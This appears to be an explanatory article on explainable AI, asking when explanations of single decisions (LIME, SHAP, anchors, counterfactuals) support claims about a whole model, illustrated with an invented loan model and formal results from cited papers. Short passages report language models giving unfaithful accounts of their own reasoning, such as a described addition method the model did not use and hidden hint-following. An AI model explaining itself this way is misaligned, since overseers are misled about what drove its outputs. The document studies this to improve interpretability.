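# When explanations of individual AI decisions add up to understanding the whole model

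## What it means to explain one decision and to explain a whole model

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to make the outputs of complex models understandable to people. These models learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules that someone wrote down. A large model may combine millions of internal numbers to produce a single output, so even its developers often cannot tell why it turned down a particular loan applicant. Researchers have developed methods that explain a model after its training, without altering it. Most of these methods explain one output at a time, but people who oversee a model usually need to know how it treats applicants, patients or users in general. The question is how far accurate explanations of individual decisions can support conclusions about the model's general behaviour.

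### Two scopes of explanation

A single-decision, or "local", explanation describes why a model gave one output for one input, while a whole-model, or "global", explanation describes how the model behaves across its full range of intended inputs. Both usually refer to features, which are single pieces of input information such as an applicant's income. In medicine, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) contrasts methods that identify the features behind one prediction with methods that capture a model's logic across a patient population. It recommends the population view for checking that a model relies on clinically relevant features.

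*Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues, 2026) defines both kinds of explanation formally. Let f be the complex model and T a surrogate model, meaning a simple model, such as a short list of rules, built to imitate f. T explains f on a region of possible inputs if its complexity stays below a fixed limit and its error in imitating f in that region is close to the lowest that any candidate simple model achieves. For a global explanation, the region contains all the inputs on which people intend to use f, while for a local explanation it contains only the inputs within some distance r of the one in question. Because the error condition is relative, T can meet it while imitating f poorly if no other candidate does much better, so the quality of the imitation needs separate measurement.

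The philosophers Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, treat scope as a comparison between two explanations. One is local relative to the other if it explains a subset of the outputs the other explains. Explanations can therefore have many scopes between one decision and the whole model. For example, an explanation that holds for half of a bank's customers is local relative to one that holds for all of them.

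### A loan model with eight kinds of applicant

For example, an invented model uses three features of each applicant: income (high or low), repayment record (good or bad) and customer status (new or existing). All eight combinations are equally likely. The model approves new customers with a high income and existing customers with a good repayment record, and declines everyone else.

| Customer status | Income | Repayment record | Decision |
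|---|---|---|---|
| New | High | Good | Approve |
| New | High | Bad | Approve |
| New | Low | Good | Decline |
| New | Low | Bad | Decline |
| Existing | High | Good | Approve |
| Existing | High | Bad | Decline |
| Existing | Low | Good | Approve |
| Existing | Low | Bad | Decline |

The rule above the table is a complete explanation of the whole model, since anyone who knows it can predict all eight decisions. Real models can rarely be explained so briefly. An explanation of a single decision covers one row, such as the row for the new customer with a high income and a bad record, whom the model approves.

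### Forms of single-decision explanation

A feature attribution scores each feature for its share in one output. The simplest kind is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each feature changes slightly. The gradient requires features that vary continuously. If the loan model took income in pounds and produced a smooth approval score, the gradient for income would be how much that score rises per extra pound at the applicant's current income.

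LIME, introduced by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), covers a wider neighbourhood around the input. It makes many altered copies of the input by removing parts of it, such as words from a text, and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a weighted sum of a few features to the outputs, with copies closer to the original counting more. The weights in that sum are the explanation. In the paper's illustration, a model predicts that a patient has flu. Sneezing and headache get weights in favour of the prediction, and the absence of fatigue gets a weight against it.

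SHAP values come from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. The calculation starts from the model's average output and reveals the features of the input one at a time, recording how much each one shifts the expected output. The shift depends on the order. In the loan model, a high income raises the expected approval rate from 1/2 to 3/4 if it comes first, but from 1/2 to 1 if it comes straight after the status "new". A feature's SHAP value is its shift averaged over all orders. With F for the set of features and v(S) for the expected output given only the features in S, the value for feature i is

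φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The SHAP values plus the average output equal the actual output. Lundberg and Lee prove that SHAP values are the only additive attribution with this property and two others: a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before.

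An anchor is a rule under which the model nearly always gives the same output. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) gives the example of a model that judges the sentiment of film reviews, where the words "not" and "bad" together virtually guarantee a positive verdict. A rule's coverage is the share of inputs to which it applies, and its precision is the share of those inputs for which the model gives the predicted output. For the approved applicant above, the rule "new customer with a high income" has a coverage of 25% and a precision of 100%. "High income" alone covers half of all applicants, but its precision is only 75%, well below the 95% that Ribeiro and colleagues required. Income and customer status together form a sufficient set for this applicant, meaning that their values fix the output whatever the other features are.

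A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the input that would have received a different output. In an example from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), a lender refuses someone with an income of £30,000 but would have made an offer at £45,000. Ideally the change is as small as possible, but several different small changes may each alter the output. The loan model would have declined the approved applicant if their income had been low or if they had been an existing customer. Wachter and colleagues suggest choosing between counterfactuals based partly on what a person can change. A lender who followed that advice might well report income and leave out customer status.

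For language models, researchers also trace the steps inside the network. In this work, "feature" has a second meaning, a pattern of internal activity that represents something, such as the state of Texas. An attribution graph is a diagram of how these features influenced one another and the output on one prompt (the text the model receives). *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) derives these graphs from a replacement model, which substitutes more readable components for part of the original network. A graph is therefore a hypothesis about the original network that researchers need to test by experiment.

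Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. When the prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce the answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Researchers use the term "circuit" for a small part of a network that causes a behaviour.

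Finally, a language model can give reasons for its decision, either on request or as a chain of thought, the working it writes before its answer. These stated reasons are easy to produce and anyone can read them, but of all the kinds of explanation, they can most easily sound right and still be wrong.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what drove the model's output, and plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on separating the two. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction about reoffending along with an explanation of it. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, because the judge mistakes it for the model's real reasoning and the mistake has legal consequences.

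In one harmless example, Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One internal path estimates the size of the sum, another determines that its last digit is 5, and together they produce 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. That explanation is plausible, but the graph shows a different procedure. The researchers point out that the model learns to explain by imitating explanations in its training data, and learns to add through a separate process.

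An incomplete explanation is a lesser fault than a wrong one, but tests can fail to distinguish the two. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, planted hints in multiple-choice questions, such as that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, and examined cases where three small models switched to the hinted answer. A common test counts the written reasoning as unfaithful if it never mentions the hint, and at least 80% of the cases failed it. But when they sampled the reasoning 16 times per case, one model mentioned the professor at least once in close to 90% of cases, which suggests that many of its individual explanations were incomplete. The other two models stayed below 50%, and repeated sampling made little difference for hints in metadata or visual marks, so incompleteness probably does not account for all the failures.

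No one can observe a complex model's decision process directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that tests of faithfulness therefore rely on proxies, and that different proxies rest on different assumptions. But the loan model's rule is known, so a reader can check any explanation of it against the table.

### Why single-decision explanations became common

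One reason to explain single decisions is practical. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that a model too complex for a short overall description may still behave simply around one input, and that a simple imitation of the whole model can mislead people because they cannot tell where it fails. LIME, SHAP and anchors need only the ability to run the model on chosen inputs, so they work on any model. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers therefore need not give up accuracy to get an explanation. These methods can also be fast. In 2016, LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain one prediction of a model made of 1,000 decision trees. But explaining a single decision can sometimes be harder than explaining the whole model. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) cites a result that, under certain conditions,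 an efficient procedure can find a nearly smallest set of explanatory features for a whole model, while no efficient procedure can find even a good approximation for a single decision.

Customers also ask about their own cases, and laws that give people rights over automated decisions focus on individual cases too. Wachter and colleagues write that a person affected by such a decision may want to understand it, contest it, or learn what to change before applying again. None of these aims requires an account of how the model treats everyone else. According to research reviewed in *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), users often find explanations of single decisions more intuitive because they relate to personal outcomes. However, explanations that differ between nearly identical cases can reduce trust.

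Developers also found explanations of single predictions useful. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it scored 94% on posts kept back for testing. But LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion, and this was enough to cast doubt on the model. The same paper proposes explaining several representative predictions to judge the model as a whole, but warns that "local fidelity does not imply global fidelity".

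### Four accurate explanations and a false conclusion

Suppose a reviewer at the lender examines the loan model but receives only the files of new customers. There are four kinds of new customer, and the reviewer gets a faithful explanation for each. In every case, a different income would have reversed the decision, but a different repayment record would not. Income also has the largest SHAP value in all four cases. The reviewer concludes that the model bases its decisions on income.

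This is wrong for existing customers, because the model ignores their income and looks only at their repayment record. The reviewer would expect the model to approve an existing customer with a high income and a bad record, but it declines that customer. It also approves an existing customer with a low income and a good record, whom the reviewer would expect it to decline. The mistaken rule "approve if income is high" still gives the right answer in six of the eight rows, because the other two kinds of existing customer have either a high income and a good record or a low income and a bad record.

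All four explanations were faithful. But customer status was the same in every file, so comparing the files could not reveal that it determines which other feature counts. A thousand more files from new customers would have shown the same pattern. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* makes the general point that an explanation fitted to a sparse sample can miss interactions between features that appear only over a substantial part of the input space. Erasmus and colleagues give a similar example of a network that outputs the absolute value of a number. "The output equals the input" is a correct explanation for positive inputs but fails for every negative one.

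The reviewer did have grounds for the narrower claim that income decides the outcome among new customers. That claim is true, and the four explanations cover every case it applies to.

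## Stating the claim about the whole model and what could prove it

The claim "Income decides the outcome among new customers" covers only applicants like those in the reviewer's four files. "The model bases its decisions on income" covers all applicants, but doesn't specify whether income matters always, usually or occasionally. Anyone who reasons from explained decisions to a whole model first has to settle which applicants the claim covers and how often income must matter for it to be true, because a single case can prove some claims but even a million can't prove others.

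### Five kinds of claim

A claim that a model "uses" a feature can be tested only once "uses" is defined. Here, a decision uses a feature X if changing X and no other feature could have changed the output. Under this definition, five common claims about a model require quite different evidence.

| Claim | What one explained decision can do | What would prove the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The model sometimes uses X | Prove it | One faithful explanation in which X matters |
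| The model uses X most on average | Very little | Scores from a representative set of decisions, and an agreed way to average them |
| The model uses X in under 1% of decisions | Very little | A full count, or a random sample if some chance of error is acceptable |
| The model never uses X | Refute it | A check of every possible input, or an argument from the model's structure |
| The model always works by the same procedure | Refute it, if the explanation covers internal steps | Evidence about the internal steps in every case |

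The easiest claim to prove is that the model sometimes uses X. The loan model declines an existing customer with a high income and a bad repayment record, but would have approved the same customer with a good record. This one case proves that the model sometimes uses repayment records. Anyone can confirm it by running the model on both versions, without having to trust the method that produced the explanation. Although the claim is modest, one such case may be enough for a regulator if X is an applicant's ethnicity.

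Claims about averages and shares depend on who applies as well as on the model. Income and repayment record play symmetrical roles in the loan model, so they matter equally over all eight kinds of applicant, but income matters more among new customers. By the definition above, each of the three features matters in exactly half of the eight rows. But if only one applicant in 200 were an existing customer, repayment records would affect 0.5% of decisions, and the claim that the model uses them in under 1% of decisions would become true without any change to the model. A random sample can support such a claim to a stated level of confidence, but only for the population it came from.

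A single counterexample refutes a claim that a model never uses X, but proving the claim is harder. The loan model has only eight possible inputs, so someone could try them all. A model with 30 yes-or-no features has over a billion possible inputs, and a model with continuous features has infinitely many. As long as some inputs are untried, the next explanation may include X, so proving the claim also requires an assumption about the model or an inspection of its structure. In practice, people often discard a feature because its SHAP values are small on average. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) studies when that is safe.

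The claim about procedure differs from the other four because outputs alone cannot settle it. The full table of eight decisions settles every other question about the loan model's behaviour, but a program could produce that table by applying the rule or by looking up each row in a stored list. Similarly, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered 36 + 59 without using the school method of addition, which would have given the same answer. Whoever makes the claim also has to describe the procedure first, because "check income for new customers and repayment record for existing ones" could count as one procedure with a branch or as two procedures.

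### Sufficient sets for one decision and for the whole model

"Sometimes" and "never" have an exact logical form, which Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, worked out for models with yes-or-no inputs and outputs. Take a model f, an input x and a set S of features. S is sufficient for the decision on x if

f(x_S ; z_S̄) = f(x) for every input z

The left-hand side is the output for a mixed input, which takes its values for the features in S from x and its other values from z. S is sufficient for the whole model if the equation holds for every x and every z. A whole-model sufficient set therefore lists features without values. Given an applicant's values for those features, nothing else in the application can affect the outcome.

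In the loan example, two features are enough to determine each decision. They are customer status and income for new customers, and customer status and repayment record for existing ones. Income and repayment record are also enough for half of the applicants, because the model approves anyone with a high income and a good record and declines anyone with a low income and a bad record. But no single pair is enough for all eight rows, so the model as a whole needs all three features. A reader with eight correct explanations, each naming two features, could easily conclude that the model needs only two.

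The counterpart of a sufficient set is a contrastive set, a set of features whose values could be changed to change the output. Every counterfactual explanation identifies a contrastive set. A set S is sufficient for a decision exactly when the features outside S do not form a contrastive set for that decision.

Bassan and colleagues use these notions to define when a feature matters. A feature is necessary to a decision if every sufficient set for that decision contains it. They prove that a feature is necessary exactly when changing it alone could change the output, which is the definition of "uses" given above. A sufficient set is minimal if dropping any member would make it insufficient, and a feature is redundant to a decision if no minimal sufficient set contains it.

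For a single decision, a feature can be neither necessary nor redundant. The new customer with a high income and a good record would have been approved even with a bad record, so the record is not necessary. But income and record together form a minimal sufficient set, so the record is not redundant either. This is possible even though the rule for new customers doesn't include the record, because a sufficient set describes what would guarantee the output, which can differ from what the model computed. Bassan and colleagues prove that, across the whole model, every feature is either necessary to at least one decision or redundant to all of them. So "the model sometimes uses X" and "the model never uses X" are exact opposites, and a single case where changing X alone changes the decision proves the first.

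### From single decisions to the whole model through hitting sets

The same paper proves that the smallest sufficient set for the whole model is the smallest hitting set for all the contrastive sets from every possible decision. A hitting set for a collection of sets shares at least one member with each of them.

Suppose someone proposes a sufficient set S for the whole model, but S contains none of the features in C, a contrastive set for some decision. We could then hold the features in S fixed, change those in C and get a different output, so S is not sufficient.

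In the loan example, two decisions are enough to show that the model needs every feature. For the new customer with a high income and a bad record, changing either customer status or income alone reverses the decision. For the existing customer with a low income and a good record, changing either status or record alone reverses it. These counterfactuals give the contrastive sets {status}, {income} and {record}, and only the full set of three features contains a feature from each.

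The reviewer's explanations of the four new customers mentioned only one successful change, to income, which gives {income}. Richer explanations of the same files would have shown that repayment records also matter somewhere in the model, even though every file came from a new customer. For example, the model declines the new customer with a low income and a bad record. It would still have declined them as an existing customer, but it would have approved them if two features had changed at once, making them an existing customer with a good record.

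An incomplete list of contrastive sets can prove that certain features are necessary to the model, and further cases cannot overturn that. But it cannot prove that those features are sufficient, because a contrastive set from an unexamined decision may contain none of them.

By the same duality, the smallest set that shares a feature with every sufficient set of every decision is the smallest contrastive set for the whole model, meaning that changes within it could reverse any decision. In the loan example, any two features form such a set. With income and repayment record, for instance, a change to one reverses the decision for new customers and a change to the other reverses it for existing ones.

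Bassan and colleagues illustrate hitting sets with the collection {1, 2}, {2, 3, 4} and {4, 5, 6}, for which {2, 4} is a smallest hitting set. These three sets cannot be the full list for any real model, because the pairs {1, 4}, {2, 5} and {2, 6} also hit all three, and the paper proves that a model has exactly one minimal whole-model sufficient set. There is only one because the features shared by any two whole-model sufficient sets are also sufficient for the whole model. A full list for a real model would include single-feature sets, as the loan model's does.

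A single decision, by contrast, can have more than one minimal explanation. Suppose a model has 20 yes-or-no features and answers "yes" if at least ten of them are "yes". When all 20 are "yes", any ten of them form a minimal sufficient set, so there are 184,756 such sets. Two people could receive correct, minimal explanations of that decision that share no features.

### Which of the two tasks is harder

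Uniqueness affects how hard it is to find an explanation. Bassan and colleagues compared the difficulty of finding the smallest sufficient set for one decision and for the whole model. In the table, "efficient" means that the time needed grows at most polynomially with the size of the model. NP-complete and coNP-complete tasks have no efficient method unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Most also believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete tasks are harder still.

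| Type of model | Smallest sufficient set for one decision | Smallest sufficient set for the whole model |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Efficient | coNP-complete |
| Decision tree | NP-complete | Efficient |
| Neural network | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |

A linear model adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. Picking the features that settle the decision for one applicant is easy, because each feature's contribution is its weight times its value. For the whole model, the chosen features must settle the outcome under every combination of values, and checking this is about as hard as determining whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total.

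For decision trees and neural networks, by contrast, the smallest sufficient set is easier to find for the whole model than for a single decision. A single decision can have a huge number of minimal sufficient sets, and finding the smallest may mean searching through them, but the whole model has only one. It can be found by starting with all the features, trying to remove each in turn, in any order, and keeping only those whose removal would break sufficiency. For a tree, each check compares pairs of its end points. For a neural network, each check requires a verification tool, software that tries to prove a property of the network for every possible input. The number of calls to the tool grows only in proportion to the number of features, though each call may be slow.

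The efficient procedures take the model itself as input and don't use explanations of individual decisions, so they don't help someone who has only those explanations. They show that proving "never uses X" can take little computation for someone who can inspect the model's structure, at least if the model is a decision tree.

### What an explanation rules out

An outside reviewer often has access only to a model's decisions and their explanations, not to the model's structure. The question is then which possible models this evidence excludes. Günther and colleagues make this question precise in four steps in the November 2026 version of their paper.

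1. The reader begins with background knowledge, in the form of a class F of functions that the model f might be. F could be the class of all decision trees.
2. The reader learns the model's output for one input x₀. The remaining candidates are F_predict = {g in F : g(x₀) = f(x₀)}.
3. The reader receives an explanation of that output. The remaining candidates are F_explain, the members of F_predict for which the same explanation would also be correct.
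4. The reader draws a random sample of other inputs and asks which combinations of outputs the candidates could produce on it. The explanation is informative if, with a probability above zero, F_explain allows fewer combinations than F_predict.

In the loan example, there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to assign "approve" or "decline" to the eight rows. If we learn that the model approves the new customer with a high income and a bad record, 128 of them remain. The anchor "new customer with a high income", with its precision of 100%, also fixes the output for the matching row with a good record, which leaves 64, so the anchor is informative.

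An explanation can exclude some candidates and still fail the test. A decision tree's output is constant within each of its regions, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Learning that the gradient at x₀ is zero excludes trees with a boundary through x₀. But for every excluded tree, another with a slightly shifted boundary gives the same outputs on the sample. Faithfulness is not enough to pass either, because an explanation that only repeats the model's output is perfectly faithful but gives the reader no new information.

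In another respect the test is weak, because an explanation passes even if it restricts the model's behaviour only in a tiny region around x₀. Failure is therefore a strong negative result, but an explanation that passes may guarantee very little about the model.

### Why common explanations fail for unrestricted models

Gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function. If a candidate gives the right output at x₀ but has the wrong gradient there, we can bend it within a tiny neighbourhood of x₀ to correct the gradient and leave it unchanged everywhere else. A random sample will almost surely contain no input from a neighbourhood that small, so we can't use the sample to distinguish the bent function from the original. For exactly linear functions, the gradient and one output determine the whole function. But Günther and colleagues show that the gradient becomes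 completely uninformative if the class also includes functions that deviate from a straight line by wiggles, however small.

SHAP values draw on more of the input space, so their failure is less obvious. The values at x₀ depend on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with x₀. With continuous features, a randomly drawn applicant almost surely shares no exact value with x₀. A decision tree of unlimited depth can therefore put each sample point in its own very small region that contains none of the inputs sharing a value with x₀. Its outputs elsewhere can then be whatever the explanation requires. The result holds even for models that add up a separate function of each feature, if those functions can be arbitrarily deep trees. SHAP values should do best on such models, since they recover each feature's contribution exactly.

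An anchor with a precision of 95% leaves 5% of the inputs it covers as exceptions, and the explanation doesn't identify which ones. If the model could be a decision tree of any depth, the exceptions could lie in tiny boxes around any of the sample points, so every combination of outputs on the sample remains possible. An ordinary counterfactual reveals the model's output for one more input, but if the class of candidate models is rich enough, it reveals nothing about the output for any other input.

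More explanations do not help, because Günther and colleagues' Theorem 10.1 extends all these negative results to any finite number of explanations. For anchors, this requires that the rules do not overlap. With a thousand gradients, one can alter the function in a thousand separate neighbourhoods, each small enough to avoid the sample. With a thousand sets of SHAP values, the inputs that share an exact feature value with at least one of the thousand explained inputs still have a total probability of zero. A class of functions that can fit any finite set of points therefore contains functions that match every explanation received so far and behave in any way on the next sample.

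### Restrictions that reverse the result

The conclusion changes when the reader knows that the model belongs to a suitably simple class, such as decision trees with at most K levels of questions. Such a tree has at most 2ᴷ regions. Some samples can be fit only by using every region, so a candidate that fits them cannot also be adjusted to match an arbitrary explanation. SHAP values, anchors and ordinary counterfactuals are therefore all informative for these trees.

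A gradient at x₀ gives information about nearby inputs if there is a limit on how quickly the function's slope can change. A limit on how steep the function can be is not enough, because a shallow ripple can still change the slope at one point. Günther and colleagues also prove that a developer can get the same effect by supplying more information with the explanation. For example, a gradient is informative if it comes with a guarantee that gradients vary only slowly within a stated distance of x₀, even if the model is erratic elsewhere.

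Two kinds of explanation remain informative for trees of unlimited depth. If an anchor has exactly 100% precision, the model gives the same output throughout a region. If a counterfactual is provably the closest input with a different output, every nearer input gets the same output as x₀. In practice, programs search for a reasonably close counterfactual, which doesn't guarantee this.

The loan model shows how much background knowledge can add. A reviewer who knows that there are only eight equally likely inputs, and who has exact SHAP values for the four new customers, can work out how the model treats existing customers. The SHAP values in a file plus the average output equal the actual output, so the reviewer can tell from any one file that the model approves half of all applicants. It approves two of the four kinds of new customer, so it must approve two of the four kinds of existing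 customer, which reduces 16 possibilities to six. Applying the SHAP formula for customer status to all four files reduces the six to one. The reviewer lost this information by noting only which score was largest. If income were a sum in pounds and the model could be a tree of any depth, the same calculation would establish nothing about existing customers.

### How much the impossibility result settles

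Günther and colleagues' definition requires certainty, so the explanations exclude a candidate only if they contradict it, however contrived it is. The functions in their proofs behave one way at the explained inputs and differently at inputs very close to them, and a lender might reasonably doubt that training would produce such a function. The framework cannot account for that doubt because it assigns no probabilities to the candidates. The researchers leave reasoning with high probability instead of certainty to future work. They prove that conclusions drawn from these explanations rest on an assumption about the model's simplicity, which people seldom state, but not that this assumption is usually false.

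The distinction between bounded and unbounded classes is also less sharp in practice than in the theorems. Every actual decision tree has finite depth, so explanations of it are formally informative to anyone who knows that depth. But a tree with 30 levels can have over a billion regions, so a single explanation may exclude almost nothing. The definition still counts that explanation as informative because it doesn't measure how much information an explanation carries.

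The theorems cover data in tables, such as loan applications, and four families of explanation. They do not extend to text, language models or attribution graphs.

Even where the explanations are uninformative, a counterfactual that changes X alone proves that the model sometimes uses X, because that claim concerns a single pair of inputs and involves no prediction about a random sample. This fits the researchers' view that such explanations remain useful for finding bugs. One finding of this type, made with LIME, was that a newsgroup classifier gave weight to message headers. The theorems cast doubt on inferring from such findings how the model generally behaves.

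Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) had already reached a compatible conclusion by a different argument in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They studied attribution methods whose scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, and for which the attribution of a sum of models is the sum of their attributions. SHAP is one such method. They proved that for model classes as rich as neural networks, these methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. They recommend defining the exact question first. Running the model many times on suitable inputs can then answer it better than an attribution does.

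### Accepting a measured rate of exceptions

Running the model on chosen inputs becomes more powerful if the claim allows exceptions. Exact sufficient sets for a whole model are often useless in practice because they include nearly every feature. A feature that affects one decision in a million has to be on the list. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, therefore study a version with a threshold. Draw a random input x, then draw a second input z that agrees with x on a set K of features. The relevance of K is the probability that the model gives both the same output:

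relevance(K) = P[ f(z) = f(x) | z agrees with x on K ], averaged over x

In the loan example, customer status alone has a relevance of 1/2, no better than knowing nothing. Income and repayment record each have a relevance of 5/8 alone. Any two features reach 3/4, and all three reach 1. A reviewer who required only 3/4 would find three equally small answers, one for each pair of features, whereas the minimal answer is unique when exact sufficiency is required. Bassan, Huang and Katz prove that the number of minimal answers can grow exponentially with the number of features.

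Adding a feature to K still never lowers the relevance for the whole model, although it can lower the corresponding probability for a single decision. For example, the model approves the new customer with a high income and a bad record. It approves 3/4 of all applicants with a high income, but only 1/2 of those who also have a bad record, so adding the record to K lowers the probability of the actual decision. Because this cannot happen to the average over all decisions, we can reliably find a minimal set for the whole model by removing features one at a time until no more can be removed. Given a fixed dataset, this method is efficient for any model that runs quickly.

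But a fixed dataset covers only a small fraction of the possible inputs. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, by Frédéric Koriche and Louenas Bounia, presents an algorithm that queries the model on inputs drawn from the full range. The user sets a maximum number of features k, a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm returns a set of at most k features whose relevance is within ε of the best possible. It doesn't assume that the model is simple, but its running time grows steeply with k.

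The method treats the model as a sum of components, each tied to a particular combination of features. If outputs are coded as +1 and −1, the squared weights of the components add up to 1, and

relevance(K) = (1 + W) / 2

where W is the total squared weight of the components that involve only features in K. The loan model has four components with a squared weight of 1/4 each: income alone, repayment record alone, status combined with income, and status combined with record. Status has no component of its own, which is why it achieves nothing by itself. The algorithm estimates the large components from queries, discards features that contribute little to them, and searches the remainder for the best set.

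This is important for features that matter only in combination. In one constructed test, a decoy feature was the only one that helped on its own, while several others helped only when all of them were present. A simpler method that adds one feature at a time picked the decoy and stopped in 28 of the 30 runs that allowed three or more features. The new algorithm found the complete set in all 40 runs. The researchers then trained neural networks on nine real datasets with between 8 and 20 features each. Their algorithm found the best possible set in 246 of 270 runs, compared with 211 for the simpler method.

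The formal guarantee behind these results is weak. The experiments used a tolerance of 0.35, on a scale where even an empty set of features has a relevance of at least 0.5. In the runs on real data, the shortfall was never more than 0.004. This is far better than the guarantee, but it was only observed on those datasets. A run took up to 41 minutes with five features allowed, and several hours with around 60 input features, at which point the guarantee became trivial. The method also assumes that features take a limited number of values and vary independently of one another. Income and repayment record would rarely be independent among real applicants.

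Within those limits, the algorithm supports claims about how often matching applicants get the same decision, which the negative theorems don't rule out. For a network trained on a dataset of credit applicants with 20 features, the best set of three was whether the applicant had a checking account, whether the loan ran for more than 18 months, and whether savings were below a threshold. If features vary independently, two random applicants who match on all three get different decisions 24.7% of the time. Two applicants picked without any matching would already get the same decision at least half the time, so this figure doesn't mean that the three features determine the decision in three cases out of four. It does show that the network sometimes uses at least one of the other 17 features, since applicants who match on the three could not otherwise get different decisions.

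## Checking that each explanation is accurate before counting it

The inferences described so far depend on the explanations being correct. A reviewer of a real model has no table of every decision to compare them with, so they need other checks. They can change the features that an explanation names, rerun the method with other settings, compare it with other methods, or scramble the model and see whether the explanation changes. These checks catch different errors, and a wrong explanation can pass several of them.

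### Changing the features an explanation names

The most direct check is to run the model again. If an explanation attributes an approval to a high income, the reviewer lowers the income, leaves the rest of the application alone and sees whether the decision changes. A single run is enough to check a counterfactual explanation. To check an anchor, the reviewer can measure its precision again on newly drawn applicants.

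Feature attributions are harder to check this way, because a score can be correct and still not match the effect of changing the feature. The loan model approves the new customer with a high income and a good repayment record. The SHAP values for that decision are 3/8 for income, 1/8 for repayment record and 0 for customer status. The model would also have approved this customer with a bad record. The record gets 1/8 because a good record raises the expected approval rate when customer status is unknown. The calculation is correct, but it would be wrong to conclude from the score that a bad record would have hurt this applicant.

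### What SHAP values cannot tell us about changed inputs

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this problem affects both SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a method that averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input, such as an all-black image, to the actual one. They apply their theorem to two practical questions: whether an applicant should raise or lower a feature to get a better result, and whether the output reacts at all to something that should be irrelevant, such as a watermark on an X-ray.

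They treat each question as a test between two hypotheses, for instance "the model reacts to this feature near this input" and "it does not". The reader sees only the attribution and has to choose. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a reaction that exists, and specificity is the chance of correctly finding none, both for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

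Someone who ignores the explanation and tosses a coin already achieves equality. The scores may do no better because they also depend on the model's behaviour at baseline inputs, which may be far from the one in question. If the class of possible models is rich enough, then for any behaviour near the input and any score, it contains a model with both, since the distant behaviour can be adjusted to produce that score. A positive score therefore doesn't show that raising the feature raises the output, and a score of zero doesn't show that the model ignores the feature.

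Exceptions include linear models, for which all the usual methods give the right answer, and very small changes, which the gradient describes correctly. But explanations of other simple models can still be wrong. For one family of curves with a single feature, the sign of the score disagreed with the sign of the slope at least a quarter of the time.

The theorem concerns worst cases, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary neural networks on eight standard datasets. They trained ten networks per dataset and compared the attributions for 20 inputs with what happened when they varied one feature at a time. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

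Direct testing works, but the number of runs it needs grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. Suppose ten features can each move by 5%, and there is a known limit on how steeply the output can change. About 20,000 runs of the model are then enough to detect an output change of more than 1% over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. Knowing the same limit does not make SHAP reliable for this purpose. For a reviewer who can run the model, an attribution is best used as a suggestion of what to test.

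### Rerunning a method and comparing it with others

LIME can explain the same decision differently from one run to the next, because it alters copies of the input at random. SHAP's explanations depend on the baseline data that stand in for unknown features. Repeating the calculation with new random copies or another baseline shows how much the random changes or the baseline affect the explanation.

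*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested how explanations change when ranges replace the exact values of a continuous feature and the prediction model stays fixed. The predicted class changed in at most 5.8% of cases, but in up to 94% the SHAP scores changed substantially while the class stayed the same. The instability was in the size of the scores, not in which feature ranked first. For LIME, rerunning the method changed the ranking more than switching to ranges did. A reviewer who wants to add up scores therefore needs more stability than one who only wants to know the top feature.

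Most practitioners also compare methods. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction and 21 had often seen them disagree. The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. They listed the 11 words in news articles that each method ranked highest, and for most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of those words appeared in both lists at the same rank. On images, LIME and a version of SHAP ranked regions similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but two gradient-based methods had a rank correlation of only 0.001 over individual pixels. When practitioners were shown conflicting explanations, 86% of their responses relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or admitted not knowing what to do.

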